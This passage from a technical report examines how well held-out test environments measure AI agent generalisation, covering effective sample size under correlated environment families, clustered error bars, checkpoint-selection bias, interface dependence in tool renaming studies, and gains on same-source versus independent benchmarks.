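Suppose a developer tests an agent in 50 environments that form five families of ten. If the agent fails in one environment because of a rule that the whole family shares, it will probably fail in the other nine too. Those ten results contain much less information than ten results from unrelated environments.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much less. For $n$ environments in families of size $m$, the effective number of independent environments is

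$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between scores within a family. It is 0 if knowing the family doesn't help predict the score, and 1 if all environments in a family give the same result. For five families of ten with $r = 0.5$, the effective number is $50/5.5$, or about nine.

| Test set, with r = 0.5 | Environments | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 50 families of 1 | 50 | 50 |
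| 25 families of 2 | 50 | 33 |
| 5 families of 10 | 50 | 9 |
| 5 families of 1,000 | 5,000 | 10 |

Adding 4,950 environments to the same five families gives the developer the equivalent of about one more independent environment. With $k$ families, the effective number cannot exceed $k/r$, however many environments each family contains. Tajwar and colleagues have 3,003 test tasks in ten groups. If $r$ were 0.5, these would count as at most 20 independent tasks as evidence about new kinds of game. When families differ in size, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* suggests setting $m$ to the average size if the sizes are similar, or to the largest size to be cautious.

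The correlation varies a lot between tests. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generates 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert rules, and estimates that they count as only about 130 independent questions. If each rule produced the same number of questions, this would imply a correlation of about 0.9. Repeated attempts at one task are also a kind of family, and in a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, their correlation was 0.48. At that level, five attempts at each of 20 tasks would count as about 34 independent results instead of 100.

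Correlation also makes it easier to miss rare failures. The 1.8% chance given earlier, that 200 environments all miss a failure that occurs in 2% of them, assumed that the environments were independent. If the 200 instead consist of eight families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective number is about 59 and the chance of seeing no failures rises to roughly 30%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies the formula to prompts written from shared templates, cautions that using the effective number this way is only a first approximation. Still, any positive correlation makes a perfect score weaker evidence that failures are rare.

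### Error bars for families of environments

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a method that adjusts the error bars without first estimating $r$. Let $d_{i,c}$ be the score in environment $i$ of family $c$ minus the average score over all $n$ environments. The clustered standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_{i<j} d_{i,c}\, d_{j,c}}$$

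where SE is the ordinary standard error. The sum covers every pair of environments within a family. If both scores are above average, or both below, the product $d_{i,c}\, d_{j,c}$ is positive and the error grows. If scores within families are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary error.

Miller measured the difference on three benchmarks that ask questions in groups. These are question-answering tests, not agent environments.

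| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

The 50 environments in five families would fall within this range. If the agent succeeds in 80% of them, with one attempt in each, the ordinary standard error is 5.7 points. With $r = 0.5$, the true standard error is about 13.3 points. A developer that expected 95% would consider the shortfall real under the first figure, but not under the second. Miller advises publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions, which would let readers notice when there are few groups. Even the clustered formula is unreliable with only five families, because it estimates the variation between families from just those five.

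Most of these studies test an agent on the same environments before and after training. Miller recommends calculating the change in each environment and then the standard error of the average change, again allowing for families. This removes much of the noise caused by differences in difficulty between environments. If the two sets of scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if they were treated as unrelated.

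Clustered error bars describe how much the average score might change with other families from the same source. They don't correct the score itself or cover the risk from a feature that every family shares, such as honest customers.

### How choosing checkpoints uses up a test set

A developer can fit an agent to a held-out set without training on it. During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and tests each one on the held-out set. If the developer keeps the checkpoint with the highest score and reports that score, the result is partly luck.

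Ivison and colleagues tested their models every 100 updates in runs of 500, and reported the checkpoint with the highest score on Terminal-Bench Lite, so that a late collapse in training wouldn't count against a dataset. The standard error on that benchmark is about 2 points. If five checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of the five would score about 2.3 points too high on average. That could explain only a small part of TMax's 16.2-point gain, but it is about as large as TMax's 2.2-point lead over the next-best dataset. The same selection rule applied to every dataset, so the inflation should partly cancel, but a lead this small is weak evidence that TMax is better.

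Terminal-Bench 2.1 wasn't used to choose the checkpoint, so its scores don't have this particular bias. They would if the team later used them to choose between recipes. The bias grows with the number of versions compared. Under the same assumptions, the best of 100 equally good versions would score about 5 points too high, and a long project can easily compare 100 combinations of rewards, prompts and settings. Choosing among them by test score makes the test set part of the training process, even though the model never trains on it.

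Normann and colleagues avoided this by using three sets of environments. They trained on one, used the held-out machines with disjoint values to choose checkpoints, rewards and settings, and used the 12-scenario benchmark only for the final test.

The middle set also needs a suitable split. In another simulation, Roberts and colleagues used held-out data to choose between simple and complex models of how body mass varies with latitude across related species. With random splits, they chose the correct level of complexity in fewer than one in five simulations and usually chose a model that was too complex. Splits that kept related species together worked much better. A developer who chooses checkpoints by testing them on close relatives of the training environments may similarly favor checkpoints that fit those families too closely. For an agent meant to work in new kinds of environment, it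 would be safer to use some families left out of training to choose checkpoints and save others for the final test.

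## Whether agents learn the interface instead of the task

Even when whole families of environments are held out of training, their tasks can reach the agent in the same format as the training tasks. A developer could build 1,000 customer-service environments with different products, policies and refund rules and run them all through one harness. Every prompt would then present the policy, the tools and the customer's message in the same order, and every tool call would have the same format. Tests on held-out environments in that harness can't show whether an agent reads the tool descriptions or has learned which familiar name to call.

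Unlike most shared features, the harness is easy to change on its own. A developer can rename the tools or reorder the prompt, leave every correct decision as it was, and see whether the agent still succeeds. Some presentations are harder for any model, so the developer also has to test the model as it was before training. If $S$ is the success rate, a simple measure of how far the gains from training depend on the old presentation is

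$$\big(S_{\text{trained}}^{\text{old}} - S_{\text{trained}}^{\text{new}}\big) - \big(S_{\text{untrained}}^{\text{old}} - S_{\text{untrained}}^{\text{new}}\big)$$

Suppose the untrained model succeeds 40% of the time in both presentations, while the trained model succeeds 70% of the time in the old presentation and 50% in the new one. The measure is 20 points, so two-thirds of the 30-point gain depended on the old presentation.

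### One task in six presentations

In October 2026, Mu and colleagues ran a tightly controlled test of this kind on the web agent that failed when they reversed the fields in its observations. They deliberately kept the setting small. The agent is Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and it works on simple pages from MiniWoB++, a collection of browser tasks. It either ticks the checkboxes that match an instruction or clicks five numbered tiles in ascending order. At each step, it receives the instruction, the page state and a menu of all possible actions as separate fields of structured text, and it picks an action by writing a one-letter code. It can make at most ten decisions and earns a reward only for completing the whole task.

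The tasks are small enough that the team could list every state an agent might reach. The team could then calculate the best possible policy and the agent's exact chance of success, rather than estimating them from sample attempts.

The training objective rewards success and penalizes the agent for moving away from a reference model, here the model before training. Under this objective, the best policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

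$$\Pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q^*(s,a)/\tau\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability, $Q^*$ is the return from taking the action and then acting optimally, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The team used $\tau = 0.1$. If the reference model finds two actions equally likely and one is worth 0.1 more, the best policy therefore chooses it $e^{0.1/0.1} \approx 2.7$ times as often.

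The order of the fields doesn't appear in this formula. The best policy can change only if the page's behavior, the rewards or the reference probabilities change, and the team held all three fixed. The team also solved for the best policy separately in each presentation, and no action's probability differed by more than $10^{-15}$, which is rounding error.

The team chose to take the reference probabilities from the original presentation and reuse them in the others, although the reference model's probabilities might have changed with the new order. The proof therefore guarantees that the right decisions stay the same, but not that every presentation is equally easy to read.

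| Presentation | States where the preferred action changed (%) | Task success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 85.0 |
| Menu as a list | 9.2 | 86.0 |
| Action codes reversed | 30.0 | 68.2 |
| Action codes in random order | 25.3 | 67.6 |
| Action codes shifted by one | 27.7 | 57.1 |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0 | 19.2 |

These results would be hard to guess from the prompts. Turning the menu from a dictionary into a list changed its syntax throughout but hardly affected the success rate. The model failed most tasks when the fields appeared in reverse order, even though their contents were the same. It may have learned where in the prompt to find each piece of information, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

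A second experiment gives better evidence that training creates such preferences. Mu and colleagues trained a copy of the model in each of six harnesses, which differed in features such as automatic checks, extra instructions or the option to make two clicks at once. They then ran all six copies in every harness. In each harness, the copy trained in it came closest to the best policy.

### Three sources of error

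An agent can do badly in a new harness because the right decisions have changed, because it never fully learned them, or because it reads the new prompt differently. Mu and colleagues separate these by giving every action a score, which is higher the more strongly a policy prefers it. Let $F^*_1$ and $F^*_2$ be the best policy's scores in the old and new harness, and $\hat F_1$ and $\hat F_2$ the agent's own scores there. Then

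$$\hat F_2 - F^*_2 = \underbrace{(F^*_1 - F^*_2)}_{\text{target shift}} + \underbrace{(\hat F_1 - F^*_1)}_{\text{training residual}} + \underbrace{(\hat F_2 - \hat F_1)}_{\text{readout drift}}$$

Suppose a customer-service agent can either look up an order or refund it immediately. The score gap is the lookup's score minus the refund's. In the old harness, the gap is 2 for the best policy and 1.5 for the agent, so the training residual is −0.5. The new harness already shows part of the order record, which makes the lookup less useful. The best policy's gap falls to 1, so the target shift is +1. The agent's gap falls from 1.5 to −0.5 in the new prompt, so the readout drift is −2. The total error is $1 - 0.5 - 2 = -1.5$, and the agent refunds the order without checking it.

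Readout drift and target shift can also cancel. If the readout drift had been −0.5 instead of −2, the agent would have preferred the lookup by exactly the right amount, even though both its reading of the prompt and the right decision had changed. In the six presentations of the web task, the target shift is zero by design, so the whole change in the agent's success comes from readout drift.

When a harness also offers new actions, a low score is harder to interpret. The return in any harness equals the best return available there minus what the agent loses through suboptimal decisions. Allowing two clicks per decision raised the best available return slightly, but it raised the trained agent's losses about ten times as much, and success fell. Two copies of the agent then received the same amount of additional training, one in the new harness and one in the old, and the copy in the new harness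 ended up better.

The team retrained agents after nine harness changes that had initially lowered their return but left room for improvement. The retrained agent beat the original in the seven cases where the new harness raised the best available return, but gained nothing in the two where the new harness lowered that maximum. A drop in an unfamiliar harness can therefore be temporary, but a test without further training still shows what happens when a customer plugs an agent into different software.

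### Renaming an agent's actions

Gu, Li and colleagues (February 2026) ran a similar test in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, using 16 environments from two existing benchmarks. They mainly tested agents trained by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's trajectories. They renamed the actions, using either synonyms or meaningless symbols. The prompt still described what each action does, and the tasks and the behavior of the environments stayed the same.

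Scores changed most in WebShop, the simulated shopping site. AgentLM-14B, which had learned from trajectories in the same benchmark, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. With synonyms, all four fine-tuned agents lost at least 70% of their scores, while none of three general OpenAI models lost more than 4 points, and GPT-3.5 improved from 46.0 to 56.4. Symbols are a less fair test, because GPT-5-mini, one of the general models, also fell with them, from 36.2 to 1.3.

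That comparison is between different models. For the second benchmark, Gu and colleagues did the fine-tuning themselves and tested each model before and after. These are the results in the household simulator ALFWorld, averaging the two kinds of renaming:

| Model | Before, original names | Before, renamed | After, original names | After, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 7.5 | 6.0 | 30.5 | 7.5 |
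| Gemma3-12B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.0 |

All four models improved with the original names, but with new names three did worse than before fine-tuning and the fourth gained only 1.5 points. By the measure given earlier, Qwen3-8B's dependence on the original names is 17.5 points, more than three times its 5-point gain. Gu and colleagues call the overall pattern partial transfer because trained agents often stayed ahead of untrained ones after the renaming, but almost nothing transferred in ALFWorld.

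The drop in scores varied a lot by environment and model. In a database environment, AgentLM-14B's score stayed at about 38 after renaming, but the larger AgentLM-70B's score fell from 42.0 to 2.0 when the names were replaced with synonyms. The team also found that dependence on the old names can rise and fall during training, which the ordinary benchmark score doesn't show.

In the failures the team examined, agents kept calling actions by their old names, which the environment no longer accepted. An agent that writes "search" when the action is now called "find" may still be able to shop.

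*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) found further evidence of this in the smallest AgentLM model. Renaming WebShop's two actions from "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut the model's reward from 78.9 to 5.5. But it still scored 75.7 when a small program gave the actions neutral labels and translated its calls back, so it could evidently use unfamiliar names in some conditions. It is unclear why neutral labels worked here when symbols had failed in the earlier study. It may be because the program replaced the names everywhere, including in earlier turns of the conversation.

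### BabyAI's list of valid actions

Xi and colleagues suspected that training in BabyAI transferred poorly because the model came to rely on the list of valid actions. If so, a developer could fix the problem by removing the list from some of the training.

A student project at Stanford tested this explanation by varying the list and found almost no difference. The result is evidence against it, but a single student project can't rule it out for other models or longer training.

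The renaming experiment is only loosely relevant, because it changed the names of BabyAI's actions and used supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models lost at most 9.5 points after the renaming, and Qwen3-8B lost nothing. So BabyAI doesn't seem to make agents unusually dependent on names either, and the cause of its poor transfer is still unknown. A list of valid actions, unlike a name or a field order, gives the agent useful information, so removing it makes the task harder. A drop in the score therefore wouldn't by itself show that the agent had learned a bad habit in training.

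### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

The renaming results come from agents that learned by imitation, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning has the same effect. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods, starting from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The agent uses 12 tools to answer questions about places in Beijing. For instance, it can look up a place's coordinates by name, then use the coordinates to find its telephone number. The team trained one copy on demonstrations and another with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, using roughly equal amounts of computation, until both stopped improving. Accuracy rose from 29.3% before training to 82.3% for the copy trained on demonstrations and 91.4% for the copy trained with GRPO.

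The team then changed one thing at a time. The table shows what percentage of its normal accuracy each model kept. Ranges in the table cover separate tests on three tools.

| Change at test time | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name replaced by a synonym | 82–102 | 92–99 | 96–100 |
| Tool name replaced by a random identifier | 74–79 | 73–83 | 87–100 |
| Familiar tool no longer does its old job | 65–78 | 50–69 | 70–80 |
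| Tool returns an error that recommends another tool | 78–80 | 59–79 | 97–99 |
| Same structure of tools, but in medical registration | 91 | 72 | 96 |
| Order in which tools depend on each other reversed | 69 | 48 | 48 |

Reinforcement learning held up better than fine-tuning in every row except the last. Lv and colleagues suggest that demonstrations almost always show successful calls, so fine-tuning on them doesn't teach a model to respond to what a tool returns. In reinforcement learning, a model that ignores an error message loses reward. The biggest gap, which fits this explanation, came when a tool returned an error that recommended a replacement. The fine-tuned model often continued as if the call had succeeded.

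With random identifiers, the untrained model kept about as much of its accuracy as the fine-tuned model did, so fine-tuning didn't clearly increase dependence on names in that test. Reinforcement learning reduced that dependence.

The last row shows a limit of both methods. In training, an agent with a place's name had to look up the coordinates before it could get the telephone number. In the test, the name led to the telephone number first. The tool descriptions explained the new order, but both models often followed the old one. This is a target shift, because the correct sequence of calls changed. Every training task used the same network of tools, so neither method gave the model a reason to work out the order from the descriptions. An agent can handle new names well and still have memorized the rules of its environment.

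The study compares one reinforcement learning recipe with one fine-tuning recipe, on one model in a small, artificial environment. Fine-tuning also used a learning rate 30 times as high, which may have changed the model more. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not always cause the collapse seen in WebShop, but weaker evidence that it generally prevents such a collapse.

### TMax in four harnesses

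The terminal agents that Ivison and colleagues trained on TMax support the more optimistic view. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning in a single harness, then ran it in three others on Terminal-Bench Lite:

| Harness | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training harness | 49.4 | 65.6 | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0 | 42.7 | 13.7 |
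| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9 | 57.8 | 12.9 |
| Terminus-2 | 37.9 | 46.1 | 8.2 |

Most of the gain carried over to OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, and about half to Terminus-2. The mini-SWE-agent result is the least surprising, because the training harness is a modified version of it. Terminus-2 differs more, since the agent has to send raw keystrokes to the terminal. The gain there was 8 points smaller than in the training harness, a difference with a standard error of about 4 points. The team chose the checkpoint by its score on this benchmark in the training harness, which probably inflates the first row a little.

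Unlike WebShop's renamed actions, these changes kept the agent's basic commands the same. In all four harnesses, the agent works in a Linux terminal and uses the same commands to list or search files. The test shows that the agent's skills don't depend on one way of sending commands and receiving output, but it doesn't measure how the agent would do if the commands themselves changed.

Comparing harnesses across studies is difficult even with the same model. Mu and colleagues also ran Qwen3.5-9B on Terminal-Bench Lite without further training, and it solved 64.1% of tasks with Terminus-2 and 59.8% with mini-SWE-agent. Ivison and colleagues found that it did better with mini-SWE-agent, solving 44.9% of tasks compared with 37.9% with Terminus-2. Time limits, the choice of tasks and hardware may all contribute. The differences between studies are larger than the gains from training, so developers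 measuring dependence on a harness should run the trained and untrained models side by side, as Ivison's team did.

### Training in several harnesses

Training in several harnesses might keep an agent from learning the interface of just one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes two such setups for reinforcement learning, one using several versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the other using a mixture of OpenCode, Pi and two modes of DeepSeek's own harness. In both setups, scores on the coding benchmark DeepSWE kept rising during training. DeepSeek also merged the weights of models trained in different harnesses and started the next run from the merged model.

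These scores show that one model can learn to work in several harnesses at once, but not how well it would do in a new one, because the model was also trained in the harnesses compared here. Leaving Pi out of training and then testing the model in it, for example, would measure this more directly.

DeepSeek also tries to make training resemble real use. It collects interaction data from employees and partners who use its models at work, then builds imitation tools with the same input formats, output structures and restrictions as the real software. For a developer who knows where its agent will run, matching that software may matter more than handling every possible interface.

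Developers can also vary the interface within the training data. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of their fine-tuning trajectories, for example by rewording tool names and descriptions or by inserting unexpected results followed by a correct response. They then repeated the test in which a familiar tool no longer does its old job, a change that the altered trajectories didn't include. The fine-tuned model's accuracy loss fell from 50.4% to 4.1%. Much of its fragility evidently came from overly uniform demonstrations rather than imitation itself.

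### Rewarding consistency across interfaces

Tajdini and colleagues argue that varied training may not be enough, because the reward still scores each interface separately. An agent could learn a different shortcut for each interface and fail on a new one. Their method, published in October 2026, adds a penalty when the agent makes different choices in equivalent interfaces.

It starts by replacing all tool names with neutral labels, so that a refund tool might become "function_01". A program then makes a second version of the interface with new labels and a new order. It also adds an inferior copy of each tool, whose description might call it slow or deprecated. Since the program made the changes, it knows which tools correspond. If $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent calls tool $a$ in the first version and $p'(a)$ the probability that it calls the corresponding tool in the second,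 the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_a p'(a) \ln \frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose the agent chooses the refund tool 90% of the time and a lookup tool 10% of the time in the first version, but 60% and 40% in the second. The penalty is $0.6 \ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.1) \approx 0.31$. It would be zero if the probabilities matched. Training uses this comparison in two ways. One keeps the agent's written reasoning fixed and swaps only the labels, while the other has the agent reason from scratch in each version and compares its average choices.

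The team tested two small models on 2,501 single-turn function-calling problems from BFCL, with 13 kinds of change that hadn't occurred in training. Some added typing errors or misleading extra tools. Six added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the usual tool and made the usual one a wrong answer.

| Training and tool names | Qwen2.5-3B, unchanged (%) | Qwen2.5-3B, changed (%) | Qwen3.5-4B, unchanged (%) | Qwen3.5-4B, changed (%) |
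|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, original names | 63.7 | 33.9 | 84.2 | 73.9 |
| One interface, original names | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| One interface, neutral labels at test time | 70.7 | 49.5 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| Varied interfaces, neutral labels | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Varied interfaces and consistency penalty, neutral labels | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

Compared with ordinary training on one interface, the full method raised accuracy on the changed interfaces by 15.5 points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger. Most of the gain came from neutral labels and varied interfaces. The consistency penalty added 1.9 and 1.0 points, and the team trained each model once per setup, so the penalty's benefit is uncertain.

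The large drops in the table also come mostly from the cheaper and faster tools, which change the correct decision, rather than from failures to recognize the same tool in a new form. After ordinary training, typing errors and misleading tools lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for either model. In the hardest version, the request includes an instruction to describe the available tools but no preference about cost or speed, so counting the usual tool as wrong is partly the test designers' judgment.

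Varied training can even teach a new shortcut, such as favoring whichever tool is listed first. One run added a single near-duplicate tool to each training interface instead of an inferior copy of every tool. When a request asked for the cheaper or faster option, the agent was right 70.8% of the time if the correct tool came first in the list, but only 16.5% of the time if the worse one did. Adding copies of every tool and shuffling them worked much better.

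The benefits were less clear in longer tasks. In the airline and retail domains of τ²-bench, the larger model's reward fell less under the interface changes after training with the full method. But a model with ordinary training earned more reward both on the original interface and under every group of changes, so choosing an agent only by the size of the drop would have meant picking the weaker one.

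In WebShop, the same approach did recover most of the score lost to renaming. With the actions renamed "find" and "press", the AgentLM model's score rose from 5.5 to 76.0 after training with the consistency penalty. But when the labels were swapped so that each action's name suggested the other action, the model scored zero both before and after training. The method therefore still needs the program that replaces names with neutral labels when the agent is in use. On requests for a cheaper or faster tool, the smaller function-calling model was 60.5% accurate with neutral labels but 28.7% accurate when it saw the original names again.

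## When training and test environments come from the same source

Renaming a tool is a simple test because the developer knows what to change. Environments from one authoring pipeline also share features that nobody has listed, such as how long a typical task takes, how precise the requests are and which mistakes the verifiers miss. When a developer splits the pipeline's output into training and test environments, both sets have these features.

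### What one pipeline passes on

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that makes tasks for terminal agents without human writers. The pipeline produced 3,255 tasks in four stages, each of which shaped every task.

In the first stage, a language model writes a request. A program gives it a random category (such as log analysis), a level of complexity and a scenario (such as a data analyst with a set of files) to keep it from repeating itself too much. Repetition is a real risk, since Liu and colleagues' generator produced little variety without outside documents. The model also writes a hidden section with the exact paths, file contents and results that the tests will need. Requests have to be precise for these tests to work, and Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks resemble programming-contest problems more than the vague requests people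 make. As a result, an agent that never asks a clarifying question isn't penalized in training or on the held-out tasks.

In the second stage, the model writes the starting files and some tests of the starting state, with up to three rounds to fix errors. In the third, it writes the tests that determine whether the agent succeeded. The pipeline confirms that these tests fail before the agent begins, which rules out tasks that need no work but not weak tests. For example, a test that only looks for a file called "report.csv" fails at the start and passes once the agent creates an empty file with that name.

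The last stage is a solvability filter. OpenAI's o3 model attempts each task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt passes. This removes about half of the candidates, many of them impossible or badly specified. But it also favors lenient checks. If o3 passes a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, the task survives with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{16}$$

A hard task with a strict check and $p = 0.05$ passes the filter 56% of the time. If a weak check accepts enough wrong answers to raise $p$ to 0.3, the task passes more than 99% of the time. The filter also limits difficulty in both the training and test sets. It removes every task that o3 failed in all 16 attempts, and o3 solved about half of the remaining tasks in all 16 attempts.

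Bugs in environments can also teach agents the wrong behavior. Suppose a refund tool crashes whenever an order contains two items. An agent that uses it correctly gets no reward, so it learns to avoid the tool, and held-out environments with the same bug reward it for doing so. *Agent World Model* reports an environment error rate of around 4% during reinforcement learning, with most errors triggered by specific agent actions. Each of its three models also failed every attempt at about a quarter of the tasks. The paper presents this as evidence that the tasks are hard, but some of them may be broken.

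### 53.3% on one test and 3.4% on the other

Gandhi and colleagues trained three small models on these tasks with reinforcement learning, allowing up to 16 turns per attempt. They tested the models on held-out tasks from the pipeline and on the 89 human-written tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 10.7% to 53.3% on the held-out pipeline tasks, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench, a gain of about one task.

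Terminal-Bench is much harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far stronger model with a limit of 200 turns, solved 42.8% of it. A weak model can improve a lot and still fail nearly every task on such a benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the model learned the pipeline and almost nothing about terminals.

Comparing odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) roughly adjusts for difficulty. Training multiplied Qwen2.5-7B's odds on the pipeline's own tasks by 9.5. The same factor would have raised its Terminal-Bench score from 2.2% to about 17.6%, a gain of 15.4 points. By this estimate, difficulty explains 27 of the 41 points that separate the two gains, and the common source could explain at most the other 14, about a third.

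Even that estimate is probably too high, because it treats all Terminal-Bench tasks as equally hard. If 90% of them were impossible for the model, the same factor would give a score of 7.3%, leaving about 4 points to explain. Subject matter also accounts for some of the remainder. Gandhi and colleagues found that their best model often failed in specialized fields such as cryptanalysis and bioinformatics, which their pipeline may cover poorly.

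That model, a version of Qwen3-8B already fine-tuned on 15,000 trajectories, doesn't show the same pattern. Its score rose from 42.6% to 59.0% on the pipeline's tasks and from 1.1% to 6.7% on Terminal-Bench. Its odds of solving a task grew by a factor of 1.9 on the pipeline's tasks and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench, so there is no shortfall on Terminal-Bench for a common source to explain. However, both models' Terminal-Bench scores represent between one and six solved tasks, so neither comparison is precise.

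The failures show more clearly what the held-out tasks missed. The Qwen3-8B model failed 77 of the Terminal-Bench tasks in all five runs. It got stuck repeating commands in 30 of these and ran out of turns in 20, with some overlap. Most of the pipeline's tasks are short, so an agent can do well on the held-out ones without learning how to recover in a long task.

### The same tasks with a stronger model

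Ivison and colleagues later trained Qwen3.5-9B on 2,492 of the Endless Terminals tasks. Its score rose from 20.5% to 28.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 49.4% to 62.0% on Terminal-Bench Lite. The first gain is 7.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Copied text is also an unlikely explanation, because Gandhi and colleagues generated the tasks before Terminal-Bench 2.0 was released, and Ivison and colleagues found no shared 13-word sequences. The tasks evidently teach skills that work outside the pipeline that generated them.

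Besides using a different model, Ivison and colleagues allowed 64 tool calls instead of 16 turns, gave the agent about four times as much text to work with, and used a different algorithm and harness. But another of their results suggests that the starting model matters a lot. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and then trained it on TMax with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning raised its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score only from 5.3% to 6.4%, while its score on the easier Lite benchmark nearly doubled, from 9.1% to 17.8%. Weak models seem to gain little on Terminal-Bench from training on either collection.

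Ivison and colleagues also tested how much the gains depend on the model that writes the tasks. They reran their pipeline using Qwen3.5-9B to write, check and repair the tasks, then trained the same model on the 3,100 tasks it produced. The trained model gained 12.6 points on Terminal-Bench Lite and 6.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 16.2 and 9.1 for the tasks written by Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on having a particular model write the tasks. The experiment can't show whether agents pick up the habits of the model that wrote their training tasks, because neither agent attempted held-out tasks written by the other model.

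### Gains side by side

The gap is much smaller in a study from Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated support desk for an online shop that sells computer parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records. Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each, and a language model judges the answers against those criteria. The team trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 tasks and randomly held out another 150. The held-out tasks use the same shop, tools, records and judge as the training tasks, so they test how well the model handles new tasks in a familiar environment.

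| Training data and model | Same-source score (%) | Gain (points) | Independent-source test | Score (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals, Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 → 18.2 | 14.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.0 → 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Endless Terminals, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 → 53.3 | 42.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.2 → 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Endless Terminals, Qwen3-8B | 42.6 → 59.0 | 16.4 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1 → 6.7 | 5.6 |
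| Corecraft, GLM 4.6 | 25.4 → 36.8 | 11.4 | Toolathlon | 18.8 → 25.6 | 6.8 |
| Corecraft, GLM 4.6 | 25.4 → 36.8 | 11.4 | τ²-bench, retail | 68.7 → 76.1 | 7.4 |
| Corecraft, GLM 4.6 | 25.4 → 36.8 | 11.4 | BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0 → 95.5 | 4.5 |
| RLVE, ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Curve only | – | Six reasoning benchmarks | Average | 3.4 |

The two RLVE results come from different runs, one with up to 256 training environments and the other with all 400.

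The same-source gain is larger wherever the table has both figures, but points on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. On BFCL's parallel calls, GLM 4.6 could have gained at most 9 points, and its gain of 4.5 halved its errors. That gain raised the odds of success by a factor of 2.1, while the 11.4-point gain on Corecraft raised them by a factor of only 1.7. Scoring rules also differ. Corecraft counts a task as passed only if the answer meets every criterion, so an agent can improve on most criteria without passing many more tasks.

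GLM 4.6's results outside Corecraft are good evidence that it gained real skill. Toolathlon has 108 tasks across 32 applications, including server management and grading coursework, and it scores agents by running checks instead of using a judge. GLM 4.6 therefore can't have improved there just by learning to write answers that Corecraft's judge scores highly. Learning to do so might explain part of its gain on Corecraft, where Mehta and colleagues noticed that its messages to customers had become better structured, though this would presumably help customers too.

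Test tasks from the training environment are a riskier basis for ranking models than for measuring one model's gains from training. After training, GLM 4.6 scored higher on the held-out Corecraft tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 (33.5%) and almost matched GPT-5.1 (36.9%). On Toolathlon, it placed between Grok-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that had scored 7.2% on Corecraft. The Corecraft ranking compares a model trained on 1,000 tasks from the same environment with models that probably weren't trained there.

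A large-scale experiment in *DeepSeek-V3.2* supports the reply to the skeptics. DeepSeek took a fine-tuned model and trained it with reinforcement learning only on its own synthetic agent tasks. Scores rose substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use, but a version trained with reinforcement learning only in search and coding environments did not improve on them. Synthetic environments can therefore teach skills that other synthetic training doesn't.

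The two kinds of test can also have different purposes. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes agents that operate websites and other software, uses held-out tasks in its own six synthetic applications to check whether such tasks are learnable, and live websites to check whether synthetic environments are realistic. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B's 53.3% on Endless Terminals is a useful check on the training material. For the live test, *Fara-1.5* adds four environments modeled directly on sites in the benchmark, including GitHub and Allrecipes. The test on those sites shows whether practice on a copy helps with the original, which is easier than working on an unfamiliar site.

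### The authors of RLVE's held-out set

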